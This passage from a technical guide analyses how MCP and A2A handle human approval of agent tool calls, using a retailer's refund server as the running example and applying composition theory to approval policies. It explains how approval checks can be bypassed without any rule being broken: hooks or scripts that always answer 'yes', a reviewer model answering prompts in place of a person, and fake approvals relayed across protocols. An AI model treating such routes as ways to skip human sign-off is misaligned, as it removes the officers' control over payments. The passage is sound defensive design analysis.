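An approval gate in the refund server would cover every path except the analysts' database tool. But the server has no screen, and its only information about people comes from messages sent by other programs. Before the retailer relies on those messages, someone has to check what MCP and A2A require each party to do for the other.

Both specifications use capitalized words to show how binding a rule is. A program that breaks a MUST doesn't comply with the protocol, while a SHOULD is a recommendation that developers may set aside for a good reason. Neither word prevents a program from breaking the rule. The MCP project uses a suite of conformance tests to score its official developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but a developer can still use a kit that passes every test to build an application that never asks a person for approval.

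### MCP recommends human approval

According to the tools page on Model Context Protocol's official site, a human who can refuse tool calls SHOULD always be involved. This is close to the Refusable requirement, since it concerns whether somebody could say no. It doesn't specify who has to arrange this, and the human could be anyone, including a support clerk.

The neighbouring recommendations do specify who is responsible. Applications SHOULD present confirmation prompts for operations. Clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the tool's inputs before sending them to the server. These duties all fall on the caller's side, and the caller also decides which operations are sensitive.

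The server has stronger duties: it MUST validate inputs, limit the rate of calls and "implement proper access controls". The last requirement is the closest MCP comes to making the refund server responsible for the €500 rule, but the page doesn't define "proper".

A harness can therefore comply with MCP and still send every call without asking anyone, as long as its developers had a reason. The nightly job has one, because nobody is present to deny a call. If the rule were a MUST, no headless run could comply.

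### Tool annotations are hints

A client that wants to prompt only for risky tools has to know which tools those are. MCP lets servers attach annotations to a tool, including four true-or-false labels:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true |
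| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same values is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | true |

The defaults are set for the worst case. But *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) points out that many servers have no annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The only MUST here requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This protects a client from a server that labels a file-deleting tool as read-only, but it doesn't protect a server whose client ignores the labels. The client also decides which servers to trust, and most clients trust any server the user has installed.

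Even honest labels can lead to a missing prompt. The refund tool only adds entries to the company's own ledger. Hungerford and colleagues advise server authors to set `destructiveHint` to false for operations that only add something, and `openWorldHint` to false for tools that stay within a closed domain. An author who follows this advice could reasonably write:

```
"annotations": {"readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": false,
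                "idempotentHint": false, "openWorldHint": false}
```

These labels make the refund tool look less destructive than it would with no labels. A client that prompts only for destructive tools would now send the €900 refund without a prompt, although nobody has lied or broken a rule. The labels also apply to the tool as a whole, so they can't distinguish a €450 refund from a €900 one. An MCP interest group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft is considering, among other questions, whether clients should evaluate some annotations during a run.

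MCP's designers knew that hints were weak. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. They settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. Hungerford and colleagues conclude that a label that is useful only when true should be a contract enforced by the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime.

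### A flag that only one client honours

Claude Code goes further than the protocol, with a flag that lets the people who run a server, such as the refund server, demand a prompt on every call to a tool. By contrast, an administrator of the caller's organisation controls the `ask` setting for connectors.

Vendors can add features like this without changing MCP, because every tool definition has a field called `_meta` for extra information. For example, Anthropic's `anthropic/maxResultSizeChars` key lets a server return longer results to Claude Code. Other companies' clients aren't required to read Anthropic's keys, and an off-the-shelf client won't act on a key it wasn't programmed to handle.

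A client that doesn't recognize the approval flag will call the refund tool as usual, so the flag fails open. The server can't detect this from the call, which looks the same whether or not the client asked a person for approval first. Checking the client's name wouldn't help either, because the client fills it in itself.

The flag is still worth setting when one organisation runs both sides. If the retailer's harnesses all ran on a version of Claude Code that honours the flag, the retailer could test it in each of them, but not in a harness that another company builds and updates.

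### Elicitation, step by step

A server that doesn't want to depend on the client's judgement can ask for approval itself, through elicitation. The July 2026 revision changed how this works, and Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* sets out the new procedure. If a clerk's agent requests €900 for order 4812, it goes like this:

1. The support harness calls `issue_refund`. The call's metadata must declare support for elicitation, since the server MUST NOT put a question to a client that hasn't declared it (so a server that depends on elicitation needs a plan for clients without it).
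2. The server enters nothing in the ledger. It replies that it needs input, and includes the question and a block of text called `requestState`.
3. The client gathers the answer.
4. The client sends the whole call again under a new request number, with the answer and an exact copy of `requestState`.
5. The server checks what came back. It then enters the refund, refuses, or asks again.

The server's reply in step 2 could be:

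```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "input_required",
   "inputRequests": {
     "approval": {
       "method": "elicitation/create",
       "params": {
         "mode": "form",
         "message": "Refund EUR 900.00 for order 4812?",
         "requestedSchema": {
           "type": "object",
           "properties": {"approve": {"type": "boolean"}},
           "required": ["approve"]}}}},
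   "requestState": "k7Qx..."}}
```

In step 4, the client would send:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "issue_refund",
   "arguments": {"order": "4812", "amount_cents": 90000},
   "inputResponses": {
     "approval": {"action": "accept", "content": {"approve": true}}},
   "requestState": "k7Qx..."}}
```

In a form, `accept` means that the user submitted it, whatever they entered. If the clerk unticks the box and submits the form, the client returns `accept` with `"approve": false`, and a server that reads only the first field will pay out. The server's author should also leave out a default value for the box. According to Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), clients that support defaults SHOULD pre-fill them, so a default of true would show the clerk a box already ticked.

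The other two actions are `decline`, for an explicit no, and `cancel`, for a dialog that the user closed or that failed to load. The client may also never resend the call, and the server MUST NOT assume that it will. A gate should treat all of these as no approval. The safety requirements then hold even if the client never resends the call, because the refund isn't in anyone's queue and no money moves.

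### A pending approval without sessions

Under the earlier revisions, a server commonly kept its unfinished work in memory while it waited for a person to answer. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the new procedure the server ends its reply, sends the client the `requestState` and keeps nothing. The person can take an hour to decide, and the server can restart in the meantime.

In exchange, the pending approval is now in the client's hands. The specification accordingly requires servers to treat `requestState` as if an attacker controlled it. If the text influences authorisation, the server MUST protect it against changes, for example with an HMAC, a checksum that only someone with the server's secret key can compute. The server SHOULD also put the following inside the protected text and check each item when the call returns:

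- A digest of the original request, such as the tool's name and the important values. This helps with the Matching requirement, because a client can't get the question asked about €600 and then resend the call with €900.
- A short expiry time. It helps with Recent, although the clock starts when the server asks rather than when somebody answers.
- The identity of the logged-in caller. This prevents another caller from using the text, but it doesn't show who approved the refund, so it can't establish Authorised.

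None of these items makes the approval single-use. If the support harness sends the approved call, loses the connection before the reply arrives and sends the call again, a server that checks only these items will enter €900 twice. A server that needs single use MUST enforce it itself by keeping a record of what it has already accepted.

The checksum also doesn't protect the answer. The server writes `requestState` before anyone has seen the question, so a client can return a genuine `requestState` with an `accept` that no person gave.

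Model Context Protocol's *input_required* explains that in the official TypeScript developer kit, each resent call contains only the latest round's answers. If a refund needs two approvals and the server requests them one after the other, it therefore has to carry the result of the first in `requestState`.

The new revision also bars a server from asking a client a question unless it is handling a request from that client. The reason given in Model Context Protocol is that users should never get a prompt out of nowhere. As a result, a question about the clerk's refund goes back to the support harness, where the clerk is, and the refund server can't use elicitation to ask the finance officer in the accounts harness.

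It would have to reach the officer through another channel, such as an internal approval page. Meanwhile, it could answer the support harness with a `requestState` and no question, which lets the client retry later.

### Form mode and URL mode

The refund question above uses form mode, where the client displays the question and returns the answer. In URL mode, the server sends a link and the user answers on a web page outside the client.

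| | Form mode | URL mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who shows the question | The client | A web page that the server chooses |
| How the answer travels | Through the client | From the browser to the server |
| What `accept` means | The user submitted the form | The user agreed to open the link |
| How the server can identify the person | Only by the client's login | By a separate login on the page |

Servers MUST NOT use form mode to ask for passwords, payment details or other secrets that authorise transactions. A retailer whose finance officers confirm refunds with a PIN therefore has to use URL mode.

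In URL mode, the client MUST show the user the full address and get consent before opening it, and MUST NOT fetch the page in advance. It also has to open the page in a way that prevents both the client and the model from reading what the user types.

The client returns `accept` when the user agrees to open the link, so the server must not count it as approval. When the client resends the call, the server checks its own records to see whether the user has finished on the page. If the user hasn't, the server can reply again that it needs input.

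This gives the server much better evidence than a form does, because the server can require a finance officer's login and record the decision itself. It still doesn't prove that a person pressed the button, because an agent operating the officer's logged-in browser could press it too, unless the page asks for something the agent doesn't have, such as a code from the officer's phone.

URL mode also fits some paths better than others. The specification warns of an attack in which an attacker starts a request and sends the link to a victim, who logs in and completes it, believing the request was their own. The attacker's account then gains the victim's access to an outside service. To prevent this, the server MUST make sure that the same user starts and completes the flow.

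On the accounts path, the finance officer is the user, so the check doesn't block the approval. On the support path, a clerk who forwards the link to the finance officer is doing the same thing as the attacker, so a server that applied the same check to refunds would reject the officer.

### What a "yes" tells the server

When a server receives a form with `accept` and a ticked box, this shows only that the client returned a yes, not that a person gave it. The procedure lets the client gather the information "from the user or other sources".

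Claude Code, for instance, supports a hook that answers elicitations automatically. This is useful when a nightly job has to give a server the same region every time. But a script can also answer a refund server's approval request, and the server would receive the same kind of message from the script as from a finance officer.

Codex can also have a second agent, instead of the user, decide requests for approval. This setting, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, covers commands that need to leave the sandbox, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, and MCP tool calls that need approval because of their annotations or the user's configuration.

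That last group includes the accounts team's rule from the earlier example, `approval_mode = "prompt"` for `issue_refund`. If somebody also sets `approvals_reviewer = "auto_review"`, the rule remains in the file but a model answers the prompt.

The reviewing agent gets the exact action and a shortened record of the conversation, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. The action runs if the reviewing agent approves it. After a refusal, Codex tells the main agent to find a materially safer way or to stop and ask the user. Codex interrupts the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews.

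A user can overrule a refusal for one retry of that exact action, but the retry goes through the reviewer model again. The model takes the user's decision into account but can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal.

OpenAI argues that the main agent is under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle to completing its task, and that a separate agent that only judges actions is easier to evaluate and monitor. It reports that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it examines. The 99% could mean that the reviewer is too lenient or that nearly all the requests were harmless, so we can't tell much about safety from that figure alone.

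This may well be an improvement for a developer who would otherwise click through two hundred prompts. OpenAI also acknowledges that the reviewer can make mistakes and offers no deterministic guarantee. But even a perfect reviewer wouldn't satisfy the retailer's policy, which requires a finance officer's approval.

Auto-review handles Codex's own approval prompts, while Claude Code's hook handles questions from a server. In both cases no person is involved, but the refund server receives a well-formed call that doesn't show this.

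### Two ways for an A2A task to pause

A2A has two states in which a task can wait for the client. It has no equivalent of a confirmation prompt for a tool call, because the remote agent doesn't expose its tools to the client agent.

A task in the state `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` needs more information. In AG2, a framework for building agents, the client then calls a function that the developer supplied and continues with whatever text the function returns. The first version below follows the example in AG2's *Advanced* documentation, and the second would fit in the same place:

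```
async def hitl_hook() -> str:
    return input("server asks input> ")   # somebody types an answer

async def hitl_hook() -> str:
    return "yes"                          # nobody does
```

The other state, `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`, is for a step that goes beyond the remote agent's own authority. It may lack a credential, or the action may be one that needs a person's agreement. For the partner's €800 refund, the support agent could reply:

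```
{"task": {"id": "task-78",
          "status": {
            "state": "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED",
            "message": {
              "messageId": "msg-2", "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
              "parts": [{"text": "Refunding EUR 800 for order 4826 requires approval."}]}}}}
```

The client agent is then responsible for getting the authorisation. If it is working on a task for someone else, it may put that task into the same state, and so on up the chain until the request reaches someone who can decide. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains this mechanism and quotes the relevant parts of the specification. AGNTCY makes agent identity software that would fill some of the gaps the paper describes, so it has an interest in pointing them out, but the quoted wording supports its reading.

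The request starts with the partner's complaints agent, so a pause in the support agent's task goes back to the partner, which is the wrong direction for the retailer. If the pause reaches a person at all, that person works for the marketplace. The retailer's finance officer isn't part of the chain.

A question can also pass through both protocols without anyone noticing who answers it. Suppose the refund server sends an elicitation request about the €800. The support harness, which is working for the partner, turns the request into a paused A2A task. A function in the partner's agent always returns "yes", and the support harness passes this back to the server as `accept`. Every message is valid, but the server now has a record of an approval that no person gave.

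### What an A2A permission covers

Even if the partner's agent returns a genuine authorisation, neither A2A version from 2026 (1.0.0 or 1.0.1) defines what it authorises. Section 7.5 calls authorisation logic "implementation-specific" and lists factors an agent may consider, such as the skill requested or the action attempted within a task. Section 13.1 requires agents to check the caller's access on every A2A operation, so that a stranger can't read or cancel the task, but each agent defines its own access boundaries.

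The working draft, as of August 2026, makes the gap explicit in section 7.6.4. The protocol does not define the "scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the decision or credential that the client obtains. In the refund example, this leaves the following questions open:

- Does the permission cover €800 for order 4826, or any refund?
- Does it come as a signed document, a login token or a sentence in a message?
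- Does it expire after an hour?
- Can the person who gave it take it back?

Under the draft, agents also MUST NOT treat the change to the auth-required state as permission for any particular operation. They can't assume that a credential obtained in that state covers later messages on the same task, unless the agent's implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension provides for this. If the partner gets approval for €800 and then writes "please refund order 4830 as well", the first approval doesn't cover the new request by default.

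An agent that requires approval for specific operations has to define how it identifies the operation and how it checks the approval before acting. Identifying the operation is harder in A2A than in MCP. An MCP call names the tool, so a gateway can at least recognise `issue_refund`. An A2A message has no field for the skill or operation the client is requesting, so the remote agent infers it from ordinary language. If the message is "Order 4826 arrived broken, please make it right", a gateway can't determine whether the agent will issue a refund.

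AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the client agent declares the operation, for example a refund on a particular order. The declaration could only narrow what the client was already allowed to do, because otherwise a client could gain authority by declaring it. A2A's registry has no such extension. The A2A project has published an experimental specification for granting authorisation during a task, the *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), and warns that the details may change.

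An implementation can already add an approval step, as AGNTCY's own product does. An administrator can mark a tool as needing approval, and a call to that tool then waits while the software sends a notification to a registered device. The notification could reach the finance officer, whom neither elicitation nor a paused A2A task can reach. It shows the caller, the agent or server it calls, and the tool, but not the order or the amount, which the retailer's policy also requires the officer to approve.

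### Why the designers left approval open

A2A can't contain a list of the operations that need approval, mainly because the client agent doesn't know what they are. One of the goals in the A2A specification is that the client agent shouldn't need to see how the remote agent works. Companies also already have their own logins and access rules, and A2A relies on these rather than replacing them.

MCP's designers wanted to leave the user interface to each application. MCP's users also disagree about what they need. Hungerford and colleagues describe developers of autonomous agents who regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, and companies that want far more detailed risk labels than MCP has. A mandatory prompt would shut out those developers.

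Adding a field such as `"approved_by": "finance officer"` to every call wouldn't prove that anyone had approved it, because the client would fill in that field itself. The field would have to contain something the client can't produce by itself, such as a token signed by the approver's own login system. The protocols allow for such tokens, but the companies involved have to agree on what they mean.

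In the table below, "the other side" is the party that relies on the promise.

| Promise | Strength | Who keeps it | Can the other side verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP: a person is able to deny tool calls | SHOULD | No party named; in practice the host | No |
| MCP: the user gets confirmation prompts | SHOULD | Host and client | No, the call looks the same without one |
| MCP: the client distrusts annotations from untrusted servers | MUST | Client | No |
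| MCP: annotations describe the tool correctly | Hint only | Server | Only by examining or testing the tool |
| Claude Code: the user gets a prompt on every call to a flagged tool | Feature of one client, not part of MCP | Claude Code | No |
| MCP: elicitation offers clear ways to decline and cancel | MUST | Client | No |
| MCP: a form's `accept` comes from a person | No promise | Nobody | No |
| MCP: in URL mode, the server identifies the person who opens the page | MUST | Server | The server does the check itself |
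| MCP: the server rejects an altered `requestState` that affects authorisation | MUST | Server | Yes, by sending back an altered copy |
| MCP: an approved call works only once | MUST if the server needs it | Server | Yes, by sending the call twice in a test |
| A2A: the agent checks the caller's access to a task | MUST | Remote agent | Partly, by trying with another login |
| A2A: a pause for authorisation does not itself count as permission | MUST NOT, in the working draft | Both agents | No |
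| A2A: a permission has a defined scope and lifetime | Undefined | Implementation, issuer or extension | Only if both sides have agreed on a format they can check |

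## Apply the theorems on which guarantees compose

Nearly every guarantee in MCP and A2A concerns the behaviour of one party, while the retailer's policy concerns all refunds together. Someone therefore has to check whether the separate programs' guarantees are enough to ensure that the policy holds. They may not be, even if every program works as its developers intended.

### Two limits of €500

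Suppose the finance department limits the company to €500 a day in unapproved refunds. The developers of the accounts harness and the support harness each add a counter, which makes the harness ask for approval once its own unapproved refunds for the day would exceed €500. On Wednesday, each harness pays out €500 in small refunds without exceeding its limit, so the company pays out €1,000 without approval.

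If xᵢ is the unapproved total of harness i, each of n harnesses guarantees that xᵢ ≤ 500. The finance department wants

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ 500

but the guarantees imply only that the sum is at most 500n.

The company could divide the limit, with €300 for accounts and €200 for support. The two guarantees together would then ensure the policy holds, but support couldn't use what accounts leaves over, and a third harness would have no allowance until somebody reduced the other two. Alternatively, the refund server could keep one shared counter. It would have to check the counter and add to it in a single step. Otherwise, two calls could both find the counter at €0 and both go through.

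Four of the refund policy's requirements, prior, matching, authorised and recent, don't have this problem. Each concerns a single refund and its approval, so if every harness meets them for its own refunds, and every refund goes through a harness, all refunds meet them. The fifth requirement, single-use, does have the problem because it compares refunds with each other, as the daily limit does. If both harnesses can read the finance officer's approval of €900 for order 4812, each can use it once, and the €900 is refunded twice. All five requirements are safety properties, so a safety property can fail even if each program checks its own refunds.

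### What each part assumes and guarantees

The condition that every refund goes through a harness is easy to overlook because it isn't a fact about any one harness. In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1993) developed a way to write such conditions down. They specify that a system guarantees a property M as long as its environment, which is everything outside the system, including users and other programs, satisfies an assumption E. For example, a circuit that expects a 0 or a 1 may behave bizarrely if its input voltage is halfway between the two, so its specification assumes that the environment supplies one or the other.

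They stress that E is an assumption about the environment and doesn't constrain it. A system can't stop its user from pressing two keys at once, so its specification can only cover what happens when the user doesn't. A line in the refund server's manual telling clients to get approval first is also an assumption, and it doesn't stop a client from skipping approval. If the server's author makes the server reject every login except the accounts harness's, the server itself guarantees part of that assumption.

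The method works well for the retailer's original arrangement, with one harness and one server:

- The accounts harness never sends a call for a large refund unless somebody has already answered yes to a prompt for that order and amount. For this yes to count as an approval, only finance officers may be able to answer the prompt.
- The refund server never enters a refund unless it has already received a call for that order and amount. For the refund to be an approved one, only the accounts harness may be able to call the server.
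- Only the refund server can write refund entries to the ledger.

The proof that approval comes before every large refund then takes six steps:

1. Suppose a large refund enters the ledger at position i of the run, and no finance officer has approved that order and amount before.
2. Only the refund server can write refund entries, so the server wrote this one. It had therefore received a call for the same order and amount at an earlier position j.
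3. Only the accounts harness can call the server, so the harness sent that call.
4. The harness sends such a call only after a yes for the same order and amount, at some position k before j.
5. Only finance officers can answer the prompt, so this yes was a finance officer's approval.
6. Since k < j < i, the refund did have an earlier matching approval, which contradicts step 1.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 each use a fact about who has access to what, and the company's four changes made two of those facts false. On the Tuesday in the earlier example, the proof fails at step 2 for the analyst's €9,000 edit and at step 3 for the refunds from the support harness, the partner's request and the nightly job. The accounts harness and the refund server still do everything the proof requires of them.

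The proof covers prior, matching and authorised. Recent also depends on a later delay, because the harness checks the approval's age when it sends the call, and the refund enters the ledger afterwards. If an officer approves at 09:00, the harness sends the call at 09:58 and a busy server enters the refund at 10:03, the approval is 63 minutes old. The harness's time limit and the longest delay after the check must therefore add up to at most an hour, for example 50 minutes for the harness and 10 for the server. The server then has to refuse any call it can't finish in time.

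Abadi and Lamport's Composition Principle gives the general pattern. A combined system guarantees M, under an assumption E about its own surroundings, if three conditions hold:

1. M follows from the guarantees of the parts.
2. Each part's assumption follows from E and the guarantees of the parts.
3. Each part meets its guarantee whenever its assumption holds.

Abadi and Lamport point out that this reasoning is circular. It uses the guarantees to show that the assumptions hold, but the guarantees hold only under those assumptions. The principle is therefore not always valid, and most of their work went into finding out when it is valid.

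### When each side assumes that the other asks

The developers of the support harness know that the refund server can ask for approval through elicitation, so they let `issue_refund` through without a prompt. The server's developers have read MCP's recommendation that clients confirm sensitive operations, so their server enters every refund it receives. Both teams can truthfully describe their program with an "if":

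- If the server asks for approval, every large refund from our harness has one.
- If the client asks for approval, every large refund that our server enters has one.

Nobody asks, and €900 goes out. Condition 2 fails because neither program guarantees that it will ask, so nothing supports the other team's assumption.

The gap is harder to spot if the teams write more confident specifications:

- The harness never sends a call for an unapproved large refund, assuming that the server never enters one.
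- The server never enters an unapproved large refund, assuming that the harness never sends a call for one.

Each guarantee now supplies the other program's assumption, so condition 2 holds. Whether condition 3 holds depends on the meaning of "assuming". If it means "if E, then M", the run in which €900 goes out violates neither team's guarantee, because both assumptions are false in that run and an if-then statement with a false condition is true.

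Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, replaced the plain "if" with a stricter form, written E ⊳ M here. It means that, for every n, if E holds through step n of a run, then M holds through step n + 1. A program may therefore break its guarantee only after its environment has broken the assumption. The run with the €900 has two relevant steps:

1. The harness sends a call for an unapproved refund. The server hasn't done anything wrong yet, so the harness violates its specification.
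2. The server enters the refund. Its assumption failed at step 1, so the server doesn't violate its specification.

The harness's developers therefore have to change either their program or their specification. If they withdraw the guarantee, the server's developers can no longer rely on it and have to make the server request approval itself.

Abadi and Lamport observe that a program could exploit the looser form only by predicting that its environment will break the assumption later, which no real program can do. A tester can use this by running the harness against a server that requests approval. The harness still sends an unapproved call, but the server gets an approval before it enters the refund. In this run the harness's assumption is true and its guarantee is false, so it fails even the looser specification.

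With the stricter form, the circle does no harm as long as the assumptions are safety properties. For the simple case in which all the guarantees are safety properties too, and the combined system makes no assumption about its surroundings, their Composition Theorem comes down to this (∧ means "and"):

```
if     M1 ∧ ... ∧ Mn  implies  Ei      for every part i
and    Ei ⊳ Mi                         for every part i
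and    M1 ∧ ... ∧ Mn  implies  M
then   M holds in the combined system
```

Facts such as "only finance officers can answer the prompt" enter as an extra part that has a guarantee and no assumption. In outline, the proof goes one step of the run at a time:

1. Before anything has happened, no assumption has failed, so every guarantee holds through step 1.
2. If every guarantee holds through step n, then so does every assumption, because the assumptions follow from the guarantees.
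3. Each guarantee lasts one step longer than its assumption, so every guarantee holds through step n + 1.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 of the proof covers the whole run. This works because a violation of a safety property happens at a particular moment. If there were a violation, some part would have to be the first to break its guarantee, and the theorem's conditions rule that out.

The same reasoning doesn't work for promises that something will eventually happen. Abadi and Lamport show this with two processes. One repeatedly copies the variable d into c, the other repeatedly copies c into d, and both variables start at 0. Each process guarantees that its own variable is always 0, assuming that the other's is, and both variables do stay at 0. Each process also guarantees that its own variable eventually becomes 1, assuming that the other's does, but in the combined system neither variable ever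 becomes 1. Such failures, which they call "sins of omission", don't occur at any particular moment, so neither process is the first to fail.

A refund can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the support harness contacts a finance officer only after the server asks for approval, and the server asks only after the harness reports that an officer is available. Each waits for the other, so no unapproved refund goes out, but the customer never gets an answer. If each program instead went ahead on the assumption that the other had asked for approval, a refund could go out unapproved.

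By 1995 Abadi and Lamport had applied the theorem only to toy examples, and they thought most practical cases didn't need it because engineers usually know the whole system and can divide it up themselves. Lamport later expressed his scepticism in the subtitle of his paper *Composition*, "A Way to Make Proofs Harder". In the refund example, the retailer owns most of the programs and could analyse those together, for instance with a model checker. But it can't look inside the partner's agent, whose developers may never have heard of the €500 rule. For refunds that pass through that agent, the retailer has little to reason with except written assumptions and guarantees.

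### Two systems that leak only when connected

The theorems so far apply only to requirements that can be checked one run at a time, so they don't cover the requirement that the officer could have refused. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, showed that a class of security requirements falls outside Abadi and Lamport's principle for this reason. McLean calls them possibilistic because they require that a system "could have done otherwise". The researchers who studied how these requirements compose were mostly interested in keeping information secret.

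The best-known counterexample comes from Daryl McCullough's work in the late 1980s. The version below follows *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote. Some events are secret, and an observer sees only the others. A system counts as secure if the visible events never let the observer rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

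System A receives secret messages and can send its own at any time. At some point it outputs "stop", which the observer can see. It then outputs "odd" or "even", depending on how many secret messages it received or sent before the stop.

By itself, A is secure because it can always send one more message, so either announcement is possible after any number of secret inputs. For example, if the observer sees "odd", A may have received one secret message and sent none or two, or it may have received two and sent one.

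System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" from outside. It then outputs whether its own count is odd or even. It is secure for the same reason.

Now somebody connects A and B so that each one's secret outputs become the other's inputs, and A's "stop" goes to B. A can still receive secret messages from outside. Let s be the number of secret messages that A and B exchange before the stop, and x the number that A receives from outside. If no message is in transit when A stops, A has counted s + x messages and B has counted s.

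| s | x | A announces | B announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | even | even |
| 5 | 0 | odd | odd |
| 4 | 1 | odd | even |
| 5 | 1 | even | odd |

If the announcements differ, x is odd, so the observer knows that at least one secret message came in from outside. If they agree, x is even. Each system could previously hide its inputs behind an extra output, but now the other system counts that output too, and it cancels out:

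(s + x) − s = x

The observer learns only whether x is odd or even, but Brackin and colleagues note that it isn't hard to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

### Repairs

The trouble with B shows when a secret message arrives immediately before "stop". If "stop" is the first thing B receives, and B has sent nothing, it announces "even". If one secret message arrives just before, B has no time to send anything to compensate, so it announces "odd". McCullough's repair was a stricter requirement called restrictiveness. Call two states of a system equivalent if they differ only in secret information. The system is restrictive if:

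- it accepts every input in every state;
- equivalent states remain equivalent after inputs that look the same to the observer;
- equivalent states can produce outputs that look the same to the observer, and are still equivalent afterwards.

A secret input alone therefore can't change anything that later visible behaviour depends on. B breaks this rule because each secret message changes the count that B announces later. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, argued for restrictiveness as a security policy because connecting restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system.

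Another repair limits how engineers may connect the systems but does not change the systems themselves. In *The composability of non-interference*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference, a requirement of the same family, survives composition if there is no feedback. No feedback means that once information has flowed from one system to another, none flows back. UC Davis' *Lecture 13, April 27* (2026) also gives a rule for systems with some feedback, which lets a secret output go back into the loop if it arrives only after the next visible event.

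These results are of limited use for approvals because an approval is a form of feedback, in which a question goes one way and the answer comes back.

McLean looked for a general account of which requirements survive when systems are connected in different ways. Each possibilistic requirement in the paper can be stated as a rule that if certain runs are possible, so is a further run that combines them or leaves out the secret parts. The strongest, separability, requires that for any two runs t₁ and t₂ of a system, there is a third run with all the secret events of t₁ and all the visible events of t₂. Generalized noninterference is weaker because the third run has to match t₁ only in its secret inputs, and its secret outputs can differ.

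Separability and generalized noninterference both survive if one system simply feeds another. With feedback, a combination of separable systems is still separable, but generalized noninterference may be lost, as in McCullough's example. The combined system can only have runs in which the messages each part sends match those the other receives, and the third run that generalized noninterference requires may not be one of them. The drawback of separability is that it forbids visible events from influencing secret ones at all.

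Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, found that McLean's framework couldn't explain some known results, including that forward correctability, another requirement, is composable. Mantel proved a single lemma about when runs of two parts combine into a run of the whole, and derived both old and new results from it. One new result is a requirement that is weaker than forward correctability but still holds however the parts are connected. An earlier paper had ruled out such a requirement.

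Mantel also showed that a combined system can meet some security requirements without anyone proving them for its parts. In the simplest case, the parts that handle secrets have no connection to the parts the observer can see.

### A client that always answers "yes"

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general framework for requirements like these. An ordinary property is a set of runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, each of which describes an acceptable system. A system satisfies the hyperproperty if the set of all its runs is one of those sets.

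Average response time is one of their examples of a hyperproperty. If the company wants finance officers to answer within ten minutes on average over all runs, whether a one-hour answer is acceptable depends on how long the others take. Refusable is a hyperproperty too, because a run with an approval is acceptable only if the system has another run with a refusal at the same point.

Clarkson and Schneider also explain how ordinary engineering can destroy a hyperproperty. Programmers often start with a description that leaves some choices open, then settle them one by one. Each step of this process, called refinement, leaves fewer possible runs. A property that judges each run by itself always survives refinement, because every remaining run was already acceptable.

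A hyperproperty may not survive refinement. Their example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, without any rule for choosing among them. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A programmer may refine this system into one that always outputs the secret bit, which is a valid refinement but reveals the secret every time.

Neither they nor McCullough, McLean or Mantel wrote about human approval in these works, so what follows applies their definitions to refunds and is not a result they proved. Suppose the refund server uses elicitation and asks about €900 for order 4812. Two runs are possible:

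```
run 1:   question, yes, refund
run 2:   question, no
```

If the server is connected to a client that always answers yes, perhaps because somebody wrote a script to keep the nightly job from stalling, only run 1 is still possible. Every refund in the server's log still comes after a yes for the same order and amount, so "approval before action" holds according to that log. But "refusable" fails, because no run contains a no.

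If a script answers, the authorised requirement also fails, because a script isn't a finance officer. With the faulty buttons described earlier, an officer does answer, so the refusable requirement may be the only one that fails.

Few developers would write such a client on purpose, but they can get the same result through smaller decisions, such as treating a timeout as a yes or reusing the first answer for later questions. Each of these decisions removes runs in which somebody says no.

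Connecting two programs has a similar effect even if nobody changes either of them. In Mantel's definition, every run of the combined system, restricted to one part's events, must be a possible run of that part. The server by itself can receive a yes or a no, but once it is connected to a particular client, it can receive only the answers that client can send. So a test showing that the server handles a no correctly doesn't show that it will ever receive one.

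Fortunately, refusable is easier to preserve than secrecy. If the client and the server are each refusable and use the same message for a refusal, so is their combination:

1. Take any run of the combined system with an approval at position j.
2. The client could have sent a refusal at that point, after exactly the same events.
3. The server could have received that refusal, again after the same events.
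4. The two parts therefore agree on a run that is identical before j and has a refusal at j.

McCullough's systems fail because secrecy requires an alternative history, and there may not be one that is consistent with both systems. Refusable requires only a different next event after the same history. If two parts can each refuse but their combination can't, they probably express refusal differently. For example, the client might refuse by never resending the call, while the server waits for `decline` and lets the refund through after a timeout.

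### Approval requirements that depend on what people know

Some approval rules do have the same form as the secrecy requirements, such as a rule that two approvers must decide independently. Suppose the finance department wants two officers to approve refunds above €5,000, and neither may know the other's answer before giving their own. This is McLean's separability, with the two officers' answers in place of the secret and visible events. For any two runs t₁ and t₂, there must be a third in which one officer answers as in t₁ and the other as in t₂.

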